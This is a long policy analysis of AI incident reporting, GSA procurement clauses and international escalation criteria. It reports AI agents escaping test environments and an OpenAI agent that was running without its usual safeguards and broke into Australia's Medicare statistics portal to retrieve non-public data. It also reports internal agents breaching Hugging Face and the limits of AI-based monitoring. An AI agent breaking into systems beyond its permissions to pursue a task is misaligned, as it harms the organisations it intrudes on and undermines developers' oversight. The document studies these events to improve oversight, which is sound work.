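The main objection to a low event threshold is that officials would receive too many reports and miss the important ones. CyberScoop writes that many researchers at AI companies think agents may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times in the summer of 2026.

An invented example helps to test the objection. Suppose that a reporting office receives 2,000 reports in a year, and that 1 per cent of them, or 20, are true precursors, meaning events whose cause will lead to serious harm unless somebody fixes it. The office uses a quick screen that catches 90 per cent of the precursors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

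true flags = 0.9 × 20 = 18

false flags = 0.1 × 1,980 = 198

total flags = 18 + 198 = 216

Only one flag in twelve is a true precursor, even though the screen sounds accurate, because harmless reports are much more common than precursors. But the screen still cuts the number of reports to investigate by 89 per cent. If each flag takes two days to examine, the office needs 432 working days, or about two full-time investigators. Their salaries are a small expense for a government that wants early warning of a catastrophe.

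The result depends on how many unimportant reports arrive and how well the screen rejects them:

| Assumption | Total flags | True precursors flagged | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 reports, 10% false flags | 216 | 18 | About 2 |
| 4,000 reports with the same 20 precursors | 416 | 18 | About 4 |
| 2,000 reports, 2% false flags | About 58 | 18 | About half of one |

Even if cautious lawyers doubled the number of reports without adding any useful ones, the office would need only two more investigators. Severity scores and a standard form would probably help more than a higher threshold, because they improve screening without discarding precursors. A flag should lead to a closer look rather than a compulsory shutdown, because by this calculation an automatic halt for every flag would cause 198 unnecessary halts a year.

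The screen also misses two precursors. Near misses often recur, which gives the office another chance to catch them. If one underlying failure produced two reports and the screen's errors were independent, it would miss both only 1 per cent of the time. In practice the errors would be related, since similar descriptions could lead to the same error.

An office that expects thousands of reports may want to screen them with an AI model. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems for this monitoring, and a reporting office should be equally cautious. Human investigators could read a random sample of the rejected reports to find out what the model missed.

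### Candour, liability and safe harbours

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. So a company's lawyers have good reason to keep a report short and vague, especially after California sued OpenAI in November over events that the company had described in detail.

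The incentive can be written as a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will report if

*R* < *p* × *H*

where *R* is the cost of reporting, *H* is the cost if the company hides the incident and others find out, and *p* is the probability that they do. Suppose that a report would lead to $10 million in penalties and legal claims, that exposure after hiding the incident would cost $30 million, and that the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. Hiding it costs an average of 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, so the company stays silent. A safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting to $4 million would change its decision.

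It is harder to get companies to report near misses, because often nobody outside could have seen them. If the chance of exposure is only 2 per cent, hiding one costs an average of $600,000, and the company would stay silent even with the safe harbour. At those odds, a legislature would have to raise the penalty for hiding incidents above $200 million to outweigh a $4 million cost of reporting. It would be more practical to raise the chance of exposure by protecting employees who report incidents and giving auditors access to the logs.

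Companies do not always behave like this. Anthropic disclosed its incidents although SB 53 probably did not require it to. Some companies value their reputation for honesty, and others may disclose an incident because they expect it to leak. But a reporting system also has to work for the least forthcoming developer.

The strongest objection to safe harbours is that they could excuse carelessness. A company might run risky tests, report each failure promptly and never pay for the damage. A law could waive fines for an unintended near miss if the developer reported it quickly, preserved the logs and repaired the fault. Drawing on aviation's exclusions, it could deny this protection to a company that acted recklessly or let the same failure recur. People who suffered harm could still sue for compensation, using the logs but not the report as evidence.

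A safe harbour for AI would also be harder to grant than the one for pilots. The FAA could credibly promise protection because it controlled the penalties that pilots feared most. An AI developer may face several state attorneys general, European regulators and private plaintiffs, and NIST cannot waive their claims by publishing guidance. Congress could bind the states and American courts, but protection under one state's law would leave a developer exposed elsewhere. For this reason, GovAI's suggestion to start with a trial is sensible. California could begin by waiving its own fines for near misses, then compare the number and quality of reports before and after the change.

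## Procurement rules as a lever on developers

As a customer, a government can also ask developers for information without changing any reporting law. A purchase condition binds the supplier under contract law, so an agency can usually add one using powers it already has. If the supplier breaks the condition, the agency may be able to withhold payment, stop using the product or end the contract.

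Agencies often buy a model inside another company's product. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and relies on a larger developer's model. The department has no contract with that developer, so a flow-down clause requires the small company to get the same promises from the developer that it makes to the department. But the small company has probably accepted the developer's standard terms online and is in a weak position to ask for new ones.

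The case for using government procurement to influence AI developers comes largely from cybersecurity. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts US government contracts at more than $760 billion a year. Companies that change their processes to win these contracts often use the same processes for private customers, and the federal cybersecurity framework has become a standard well outside government.

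### Federal AI purchasing before 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led the White House budget office (OMB) to set minimum risk practices for AI and require them in federal contracts. Schoemaker called this a good first step but thought two categories, systems that affect safety and systems that affect rights, were too few. Under these standards, an agency would treat a sorting arm on an assembly line the same way as the seeker on a missile.

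The Trump administration set its own rules for the use and purchase of AI in two OMB memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles". A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment".

Baker Botts thinks the OMB chose that phrase deliberately, because it could trigger liability under the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly bills the government while breaking a material condition can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each invoice. If a supplier billed $2 million a month for six months and a court treated the whole $12 million as the loss, the damages would be $36 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million for an unreported incident. Private individuals, including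 a supplier's own employees, can bring these cases for the government, which would help with violations that only insiders can see. They started 1,297 cases in the 2025 financial year. However, the Supreme Court has held that calling a condition material does not by itself make it material, and the December memorandum concerns political neutrality rather than dangerous capabilities.

### Three versions of one clause

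The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. On 6 March 2026 it published draft clause 552.239-7001 in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft covered both AI that a contractor supplied to the government and AI that it used while doing the work. It allowed only "American AI Systems", gave the government ownership of its data and any custom versions of a model, and made the main contractor responsible for every company behind the product.

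GSA published a second version on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The new draft applied only to large language models that process government data, but its requirements still had to flow down through the whole supply chain, including to developers with no direct federal contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The law firm PilieroMazza considered the obligations more detailed and enforceable than before for contractors still in scope.

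GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its standing regulations. It took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow, with another chance to comment. Until then the clause is GSA policy, and officials may add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

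| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI supplied to the government or used in the contractor's work | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, if they are a material feature and handle government data |
| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Companies reached | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that do specified AI work and handle government data |
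| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

The final version of the US General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office software with a built-in language model. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause does not apply if the supplier uses the model only in its own internal systems, or if the government does not need the model, use it or put any data through it. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service.

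The final text changed what starts the 72-hour clock. The March draft tied the clock to an incident and pointed to the definition in a 2014 federal information security law, which includes imminent threats to a computer system as well as actual breaches, although Baker Botts objected that the draft did not define the term. Under the final clause, a contractor must tell the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. A model's escape from its developer's test environment would not necessarily be a violation, because the clause governs the government's data and the product the government bought.

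### Which terms could give early warning

Despite its title, the clause contains several terms that could prompt action before anyone is hurt. Others protect data or serve different aims.

| Term in the final clause | Main purpose | Useful before an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens guardrails or truthfulness | Warn the buyer | Yes, though the change may already be in use |
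| Access to a successor model for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Let the buyer test before switching | Yes |
| Automated tests run by the government | Check the product as its staff use it | Yes, if the tests look for dangerous behaviour |
| Right to suspend use | Stop the agency's own use | Yes |
| Summary of an AI agent's recorded steps | Let the buyer trace what happened | Sometimes, because it may reveal a near miss |
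| 72-hour notice of a violation | Enforce the contract | Rarely |
| Limits on access to data, and deletion when the contract ends | Protect data | No |
| Rules on foreign control | Protect the supply chain | Only indirectly |
| Reasonable efforts to answer factual questions accurately | Improve accuracy | No |

The seven-day notice is the term closest to an evaluation trigger. A supplier must report a change that materially reduces a model's safeguards and describe how it assessed the change. But the notice doesn't cover gains in ability. If an update made a model much better at hacking but left its filters unchanged, the supplier might not have to report it, even though a failure of those filters could now do more harm.

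The agency could catch that update by testing for it during the evaluation window for a successor model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, warns that the supplier need only make "reasonable efforts" to provide access. If another company decides when to retire the old model, the main contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and seek access to the replacement as soon as it is available.

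These windows are realistic by commercial standards. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and named a replacement. An agency that started testing the replacement on the first day would have had time for two 30-day windows. But a replacement is often already on sale to the public when an agency gets it, so the window mainly protects the agency.

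Thirty days is also short for an agency with no tests of its own. In the earlier illustration of lead time, a government took 60 days just to decide how to respond to a new capability. Zava writes that without a set of tests, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". An agency buying a chatbot to draft letters has little reason to write tests of hacking ability, so a central body such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would probably have to supply them.

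The government may run automated tests on the system as configured for its own users. This could reveal problems that the developer's tests missed, because a model connected to an agency's files and email can do things that the model alone could not. The March draft let the government keep its test questions and methods secret, which makes it harder for suppliers to prepare a model for the test, but also to dispute a bad result. The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that different people could read this phrase very differently. An agency could use the same testing power to look for dangerous behaviour or to put political pressure on a supplier.

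Suspension is the strongest response in the clause, and it lets an agency stop using a model without going to court or proving that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But an agency that depends on the model may hesitate to suspend it without a replacement. The March draft dealt with part of this problem by requiring suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, which makes switching easier.

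A contracting officer who receives a warning may not recognise it as a sign of danger or know which other agencies should hear about it. Schoemaker recommends training the officials who buy AI and writing contracts that, where necessary, compel suppliers to report AI incidents and share the reports across agencies.

### Who answers for another company's model

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of which objected to how it divided responsibility. Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for systems it doesn't control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Nvidia raised the opposite concern, that the publisher of an open-weight model might have to meet duties concerning government data it never receives (Will, 2026, *Revised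 GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, made a similar complaint in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It said contractors could be responsible only for "matters within their control", and that they generally could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed several changes in the June draft but asked for a phased start and warned about the burden of compliance.

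GSA accepted part of this criticism. The final clause requires the main contractor to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and its requirements flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer therefore has duties if an integrator sends an agency's questions to the developer's servers, but probably has none if the integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because the developer then handles no government data.

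This rule is sensible for protecting data, because a company can't leak data it never received. It is less suitable for early warning, because the developer of a downloaded model is still likely to know most about what the model can do and may be the first to discover a dangerous capability. A separate, lighter duty could require the integrator to monitor the developer's published safety notices and pass any warning to the agency. The developer, which is outside the contract, would not have to promise anything.

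### The cybersecurity precedent

Defence contracts required incident reports before any AI law did. In 2013 the Defense Department adopted a clause that gave contractors 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident affecting certain technical information, and required them to preserve images of affected systems for 90 days. It later widened the clause and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt security controls from NIST. GSA's March draft used the same 72-hour period for reporting and 90-day period for keeping evidence.

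At first, contractors could declare themselves secure. In 2019 an audit of nine of them found that they were not meeting many of the controls, including some of the most basic. The department then introduced three levels of assessment: a self-assessment by the supplier, a review of its security plan with an interview, and an on-site inspection. Schoemaker describes these as low, medium and high confidence. The same distinction is useful for AI evaluations, because a developer's own test result gives a buyer less confidence than one that an outsider has repeated.

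The department also planned the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required on-site checks before a company could win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to the use of private auditors. The department then revised the plan, cutting the number of suppliers that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

The figures Schoemaker reports help explain the resistance. A self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. The $22,700 difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year across 78,085 suppliers, not counting the cost of the security controls.

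The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, began with self-assessments in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase in July. Officials feared the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*). The department kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*), and contractors must still meet the existing requirements for protecting sensitive information (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

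The duty to report incidents came into force quickly, but independent checks for many contractors were still on hold 13 years after the first reporting clause. In 2024, before the suspension, Schoemaker concluded that the government should reserve audits for the riskiest systems. In Schoemaker's view, private auditors could do much of the work because the government has too few skilled staff, but a public official should make the final decision and a central body of experts should oversee the audits.

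This advice suits frontier AI better than it suited defence suppliers. The main objection to CMMC was its cost for tens of thousands of mostly smaller companies. Only a few developers train the strongest models, and an outside evaluation of each new model would cost little compared with training it. Compliance would be harder to judge, however. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its files, but evaluators still disagree about which test score means a model is dangerous.

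Canada's federal government already scales its requirements by risk under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and required departments to comply by April 2020. Before a department starts using a system that makes or helps to make administrative decisions, it must complete an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision. A department that licenses a supplier's software must keep the right to access and test the software if an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary.

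The assessment comes before anyone can be harmed, so it works as an early trigger. But it measures how a decision could affect the people it concerns, such as applicants for benefits, so it would not show whether the underlying model could help an outsider attack a power grid.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Using procurement to make AI safer depends on the buyer wanting a safer product, which GSA's March draft called into question. Under the draft, the government would have had a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The ban on refusals was aimed at filters, standing instructions and usage restrictions that a company adds after training. Developers would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained.

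The same draft required suppliers to report any change that weakened a model's guardrails. A supplier that removed a restriction at an agency's demand could therefore have had to report the removal to that same agency. Baker Botts identifies another tension, between removing refusals and the draft's demand for truthful answers. Developers sometimes make a model refuse because it cannot answer reliably, and an agency that removed such a refusal might get a confident but wrong answer instead.

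The issue had already come up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup" with the company. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early March, the week GSA published its draft, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company. GSA removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule.

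The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. A private company answers to none of the people affected, and a supplier's restriction could stop a system from working in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon also said it had no plans to use AI in the two ways Anthropic had ruled out. Its argument about who should have authority is strong, particularly if every supplier set its own list of forbidden missions.

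Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human judgement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can infer from scattered data. There is good reason to listen to a developer about reliability, because it knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does. Anthropic's surveillance argument is more a claim about what the law ought to be. The company could reasonably decline to sell its models for surveillance, but it is harder to see why its view should bind a government that buys elsewhere.

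If the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the contract and chosen another supplier. It instead punished the company with a supply chain designation, which also puts pressure on other contractors to stop using its products in defence work. Anthropic sued on 9 March. In interim rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the designation on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the case. The NSA was working with Mythos by June, so the government had not stopped using Anthropic's models altogether. Anthropic joined the White House Accord in September.

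In its June draft, GSA also pulled back from the sweeping licence it first proposed and required the government to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In October, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a better balance, but thought an official could still use it to try to "force the hand of a vendor".

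Whether having fewer safeguards for a government user adds danger depends on who has access and what they can do with it. Defenders need to study attacks, and Anthropic itself lifted some safeguards for the trusted users of Mythos 5. But a developer that can lose its federal business for keeping a restriction has a reason to write fewer of them, and a buyer that can withdraw that business is poorly placed to decide alone which safeguards are enough.

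### What government purchases do not reach

The final GSA clause would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, even if it had been in force in July. One of the two models was an unreleased research model, so no agency could have bought it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards only for the test, so it would have had no weaker guardrails to report to a government customer.

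The clause also excludes most AI that contractors use only internally. This exemption means that a construction company does not have to certify its spell checker, but it also covers developers' own use of unreleased models.

For models that the government does buy, the strength of the lever depends on how much the developer would lose. A developer that looks only at profit will accept a condition if

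profit margin × government sales > cost of meeting the condition

Suppose a developer sells the government $200 million of AI at a 30 per cent margin, making a profit of $60 million. It would accept a testing and reporting condition that cost $10 million. But if the government asked it to delay a model for two months, and that model would bring in $1 billion a month in revenue from private customers at the same margin, the delay would cost it $600 million in profit. The developer would give up the government's business instead. To change its mind, the government would need to buy $2 billion of AI from that one company. According to Schoemaker, all federal contracts for AI capabilities came to $3.3 billion in 2022.

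The amounts are larger now, and a federal contract brings prestige and other business that the formula leaves out. Still, the comparison suggests that purchase conditions work better for obtaining tests, records and notices than for delaying a release. Baker Botts warns that if the terms cost the leading companies more than the sales are worth, agencies will be left with smaller and less capable suppliers.

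Schoemaker hopes that good practices will spread to private customers, but this is also less likely for some AI safeguards. A company that secures its network for the Pentagon has usually secured it for everyone, but it can easily switch a model's filters on for one customer and off for another, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Test results are more likely to help others, because a flaw that an agency finds in a shared model exists for every customer. The March draft let the government give its results to the supplier but did not require it to. Requiring the government to pass on serious findings would be a simple improvement.

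### Evaluation as a condition of eligibility

A more ambitious proposal is to make pre-release evaluation part of the requirements for federal contracts. A mild version is Mengesha's registry of if-then plans, in which a good plan could help a developer qualify for government work. A stronger rule would exclude any frontier model that an independent body had not tested before its public release. This would give developers a commercial reason to use the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

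In the invented example, the rule would work only if the evaluation caused almost no delay. A developer with $60 million of profit at stake would accept a test that ran alongside its own final checks, but would skip one that delayed the release by a month, because the delay would cost it $300 million. The government would therefore need enough testers to start on the day a model arrived. It could also move the evaluation deadline from the model's release to its first use by an agency. Developers would accept that more readily, but the public would already have the model when it was tested.

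The rule would also have to specify what counts as passing. If a dangerous capability alone made a model ineligible, the government could not have bought Mythos, whose ability to find flaws made it valuable to defenders. A better rule would require a completed evaluation and safeguards that match the result. If the evaluation found high capability, the government could then restrict access to the model within government, monitor its use there more closely, and warn the agencies that protect critical infrastructure.

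Open-weight models need separate treatment. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks for the time being, according to a New York Times report cited in Will's August article. If eligibility depended on that review, agencies would have to either exclude open-weight models or exempt them. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a letter defending open-weight models, which let users inspect a system and avoid depending on one supplier. An exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds because releasing weights is irreversible, which makes testing before release more important than it is for closed models.

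Procurement conditions also carry legal risk. Baker Botts notes that the most aggressive parts of GSA's March draft rested on a general power to buy with "economy and efficiency", and that three federal appeals courts have applied a stricter test to presidential orders that used procurement for broader ends. A condition on the model an agency will use is fairly easy to defend, since any buyer may ask whether a product is safe, but a condition on everything the developer trains, including models the government will never buy, looks much more like regulation, and the government would probably need Congress to authorize it.

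## Deciding when a warning should cross borders

Contract terms and domestic reporting laws do little for a country whose only connection with an AI model is that the model broke into one of its computers. Australia was in this position in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a web portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

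Most of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

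| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | A few staff at the agency |
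| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | The agency's technology executives |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cyber officials hear of the breach | Central government |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals it | The public |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the Australian government. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Faster detection could have saved about twice as much time.

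The harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Albanese said officials did not believe the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He still raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

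The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that Australia had tested its procedures against malicious hackers but had not designed them to recognise an incident of this kind, and that officials were unsure how novel it was. OpenAI stated in its email that one of its models had got into the server, but called the problem a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began checking for a flaw to repair. An email sent directly to the AI Safety Institute would probably have reached ministers sooner.

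### Did anyone have to tell Australia?

No rule clearly required OpenAI to warn the Australian government. Reports under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act go to those governments' own authorities, so Australia would not have received one under either law even if the breach had met its definition of an incident. The Australian review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which implies that no suitable duty already existed.

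By late September, the Australian government was considering compulsory reporting as part of AI laws due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It also ordered departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

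The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes the firmer plan that followed on 10 November. A new regulator could penalise companies that break safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the review suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

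The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but they contain no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). "Rapidly" also needs a specific time limit and a defined starting point. A deadline that ran from discovery would not address slow detection.

Enforcement would depend on what a foreign developer has to lose in Australia. A developer with no staff, customers or property there could ignore the regulator. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to do research and training in Australia as a way to gain leverage. This might work with OpenAI, though a government that is trying to attract a company may be reluctant to punish it.

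### Eight questions for an international warning

If every country wrote its own rule, a developer whose agents had touched systems in 30 countries might have to apply 30 definitions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test for deciding when an AI incident needs attention beyond the country handling it. The paper came out in April, two months before the Medicare breach.

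The eight criteria for escalating a warning draw on the EU AI Act, SB 53 and a review of how escalation decisions are made in public health, nuclear safety, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and disaster relief. They were chosen from a longer list because they affected the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and would be workable with the information people have early in an incident. They were then arranged as a flowchart, which was tried on real cases.

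The flowchart has three possible results: an escalation that brings governments together to act, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no need for international action. The last column of the table shows who is likely to hold the evidence for each step.

| Criterion | Question | Result | Evidence and likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | A confident "no" ends the process | Agent logs (developer) and server records (victim) |
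| 2. Scope | Does the incident fall in an excluded field? | All cases continue, because the framework excludes no field | How people were using the system (operator) |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Any "yes" means escalation | Conversations, security logs and shutdown tests (developer) |
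| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together | Reports from many developers (no single body) |
| 5. Severity | Has harm in a recognised category reached one of the top two of five levels? | Escalation | Injuries and losses (victims, hospitals, police) |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across a border? | Escalation or alert | Lists of products that rely on the model (developers, cloud providers) |
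| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalation | Recovery reports (victim) and effects abroad (foreign authorities) |
| 8. Near miss | Did a near miss or hazard expose a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Analysis of the failure (developer) |

The immediate triggers do not require proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a country must report any case of smallpox, however mild. The severity step, by contrast, requires someone to establish how much damage the incident has done. A government can change the severity level without changing the rest of the flowchart, so countries with different tolerances for risk can still use the same questions.

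A case escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries, however small the harm is. If harm is still spreading across a border, the case escalates when containing it requires action abroad or the damage is permanent. Otherwise, the case produces an alert.

For permanent damage, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the share of the original state that nobody can restore, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. They assess it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and restoring the wider society. Their estimate of the total damage is

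*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the cost for each affected party, *N* is the number of parties and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal state. Suppose that a corrupted model affects 400 hospitals at $50,000 each, and that *C*ᵣ is $3 million. If the first report cannot rule out that 80 per cent of the damage is permanent, the estimate is $19 million. If investigators later put the share at 10 per cent, it falls to $5 million.

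The decision to escalate uses only the worst plausible value of *D*. This is reasonable when acting late would rule out a remedy, and officials can stand down after a false alarm. But the worst plausible value will be high for almost any unfamiliar failure, so a cautious assessor could escalate far more cases than governments have time to discuss.

### The Medicare breach under the criteria

If OpenAI had applied the criteria on 12 August, when it had recorded the breach, the case would have reached the immediate triggers, because an AI agent plainly caused the breach and the framework has no exclusions. The case involved no weapons and no stolen weights. Whether it met the trigger on control depends on which version OpenAI used. In their summary, Gomez and colleagues refer to a system that "has evaded the control" of its developer, which fits an agent that broke into a government portal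 unnoticed. The flowchart's test is whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down, and OpenAI could have said that it was able to stop its agent. Being able to stop an agent is of little use while nobody knows what it is doing, so the summary's wording is better for early warning.

If OpenAI had used the flowchart's wording and treated the breach as a single incident, the harm would have been too minor to meet the severity threshold. The breach had occurred in one country and did not appear to be spreading. Nobody could undo the agent's reading of non-public data, but this seemed unlikely to hurt other countries. Other developers also run agents with fewer safeguards during training, so the last criterion would have applied and the result would have been an alert.

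The result would be different if OpenAI had linked the breach to the attack on Hugging Face, which began 22 days later. In both cases, internal agents without the usual safeguards entered another organization's systems while pursuing a task. If assessors treated that as a shared cause, the cluster would include harm in Australia and the United States and would qualify for escalation.

The single-incident result shows a weakness in the spread criterion, which counts the countries where harm occurs but ignores where the developer is. An American company's agent broke into an Australian system, but the harm was in only one country. An alert might have gone to other developers without anyone making sure Australia knew. An extra rule would fix this by requiring developers to tell another country's government whenever their system acts there without permission, whatever the severity.

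Even perfect criteria would not have produced a warning on 19 June. The breach took about an hour, but OpenAI appears not to have noticed it for weeks, and Services Australia did not know it had anything to report.

### What the test cases revealed

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten cases from the public AI Incident Database. They chose cases involving manipulation, loss of control, dangerous weapons and cyberattacks, as well as less familiar problems such as corrupted training data. For each, they asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence people would have had at the time. They then altered the facts to see when the result changed.

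The Pravda network, a Russian influence operation, exposed the largest gap in the evidence because it produced no signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors discovered it, so a reporting scheme that relied on developers would have missed it. The network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, and a 2025 audit found major chatbots repeating its claims as fact. Gomez and colleagues consider full repair practically impossible, since several companies would have to retrain their models together.

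The tests and the comparison with existing laws also showed why a developer may fail to report something it has seen. A company can detect the theft of its model's weights but usually cannot see what the thief does next, so it has nothing to report under a rule that requires confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues extend this criticism to SB 53, but they cite the law's whistleblower definition, and its reporting rule is even narrower.

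Warnings can also fail because of legal wording. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer cannot easily judge during an emergency. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to choose measurable substitutes in advance. One might be the number of people whose benefits a faulty system had stopped, though any such number would miss some real violations.

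Ten cases can reveal faults in a flowchart but are too few to measure its accuracy. If a framework caught all ten cases in a random sample, it could still miss up to 26 per cent of similar incidents, at the 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). These cases were not a random sample, and the team that designed the framework also judged the results. The test also does not show how many false alarms the criteria would cause in a year.

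### Patterns that no single report reveals

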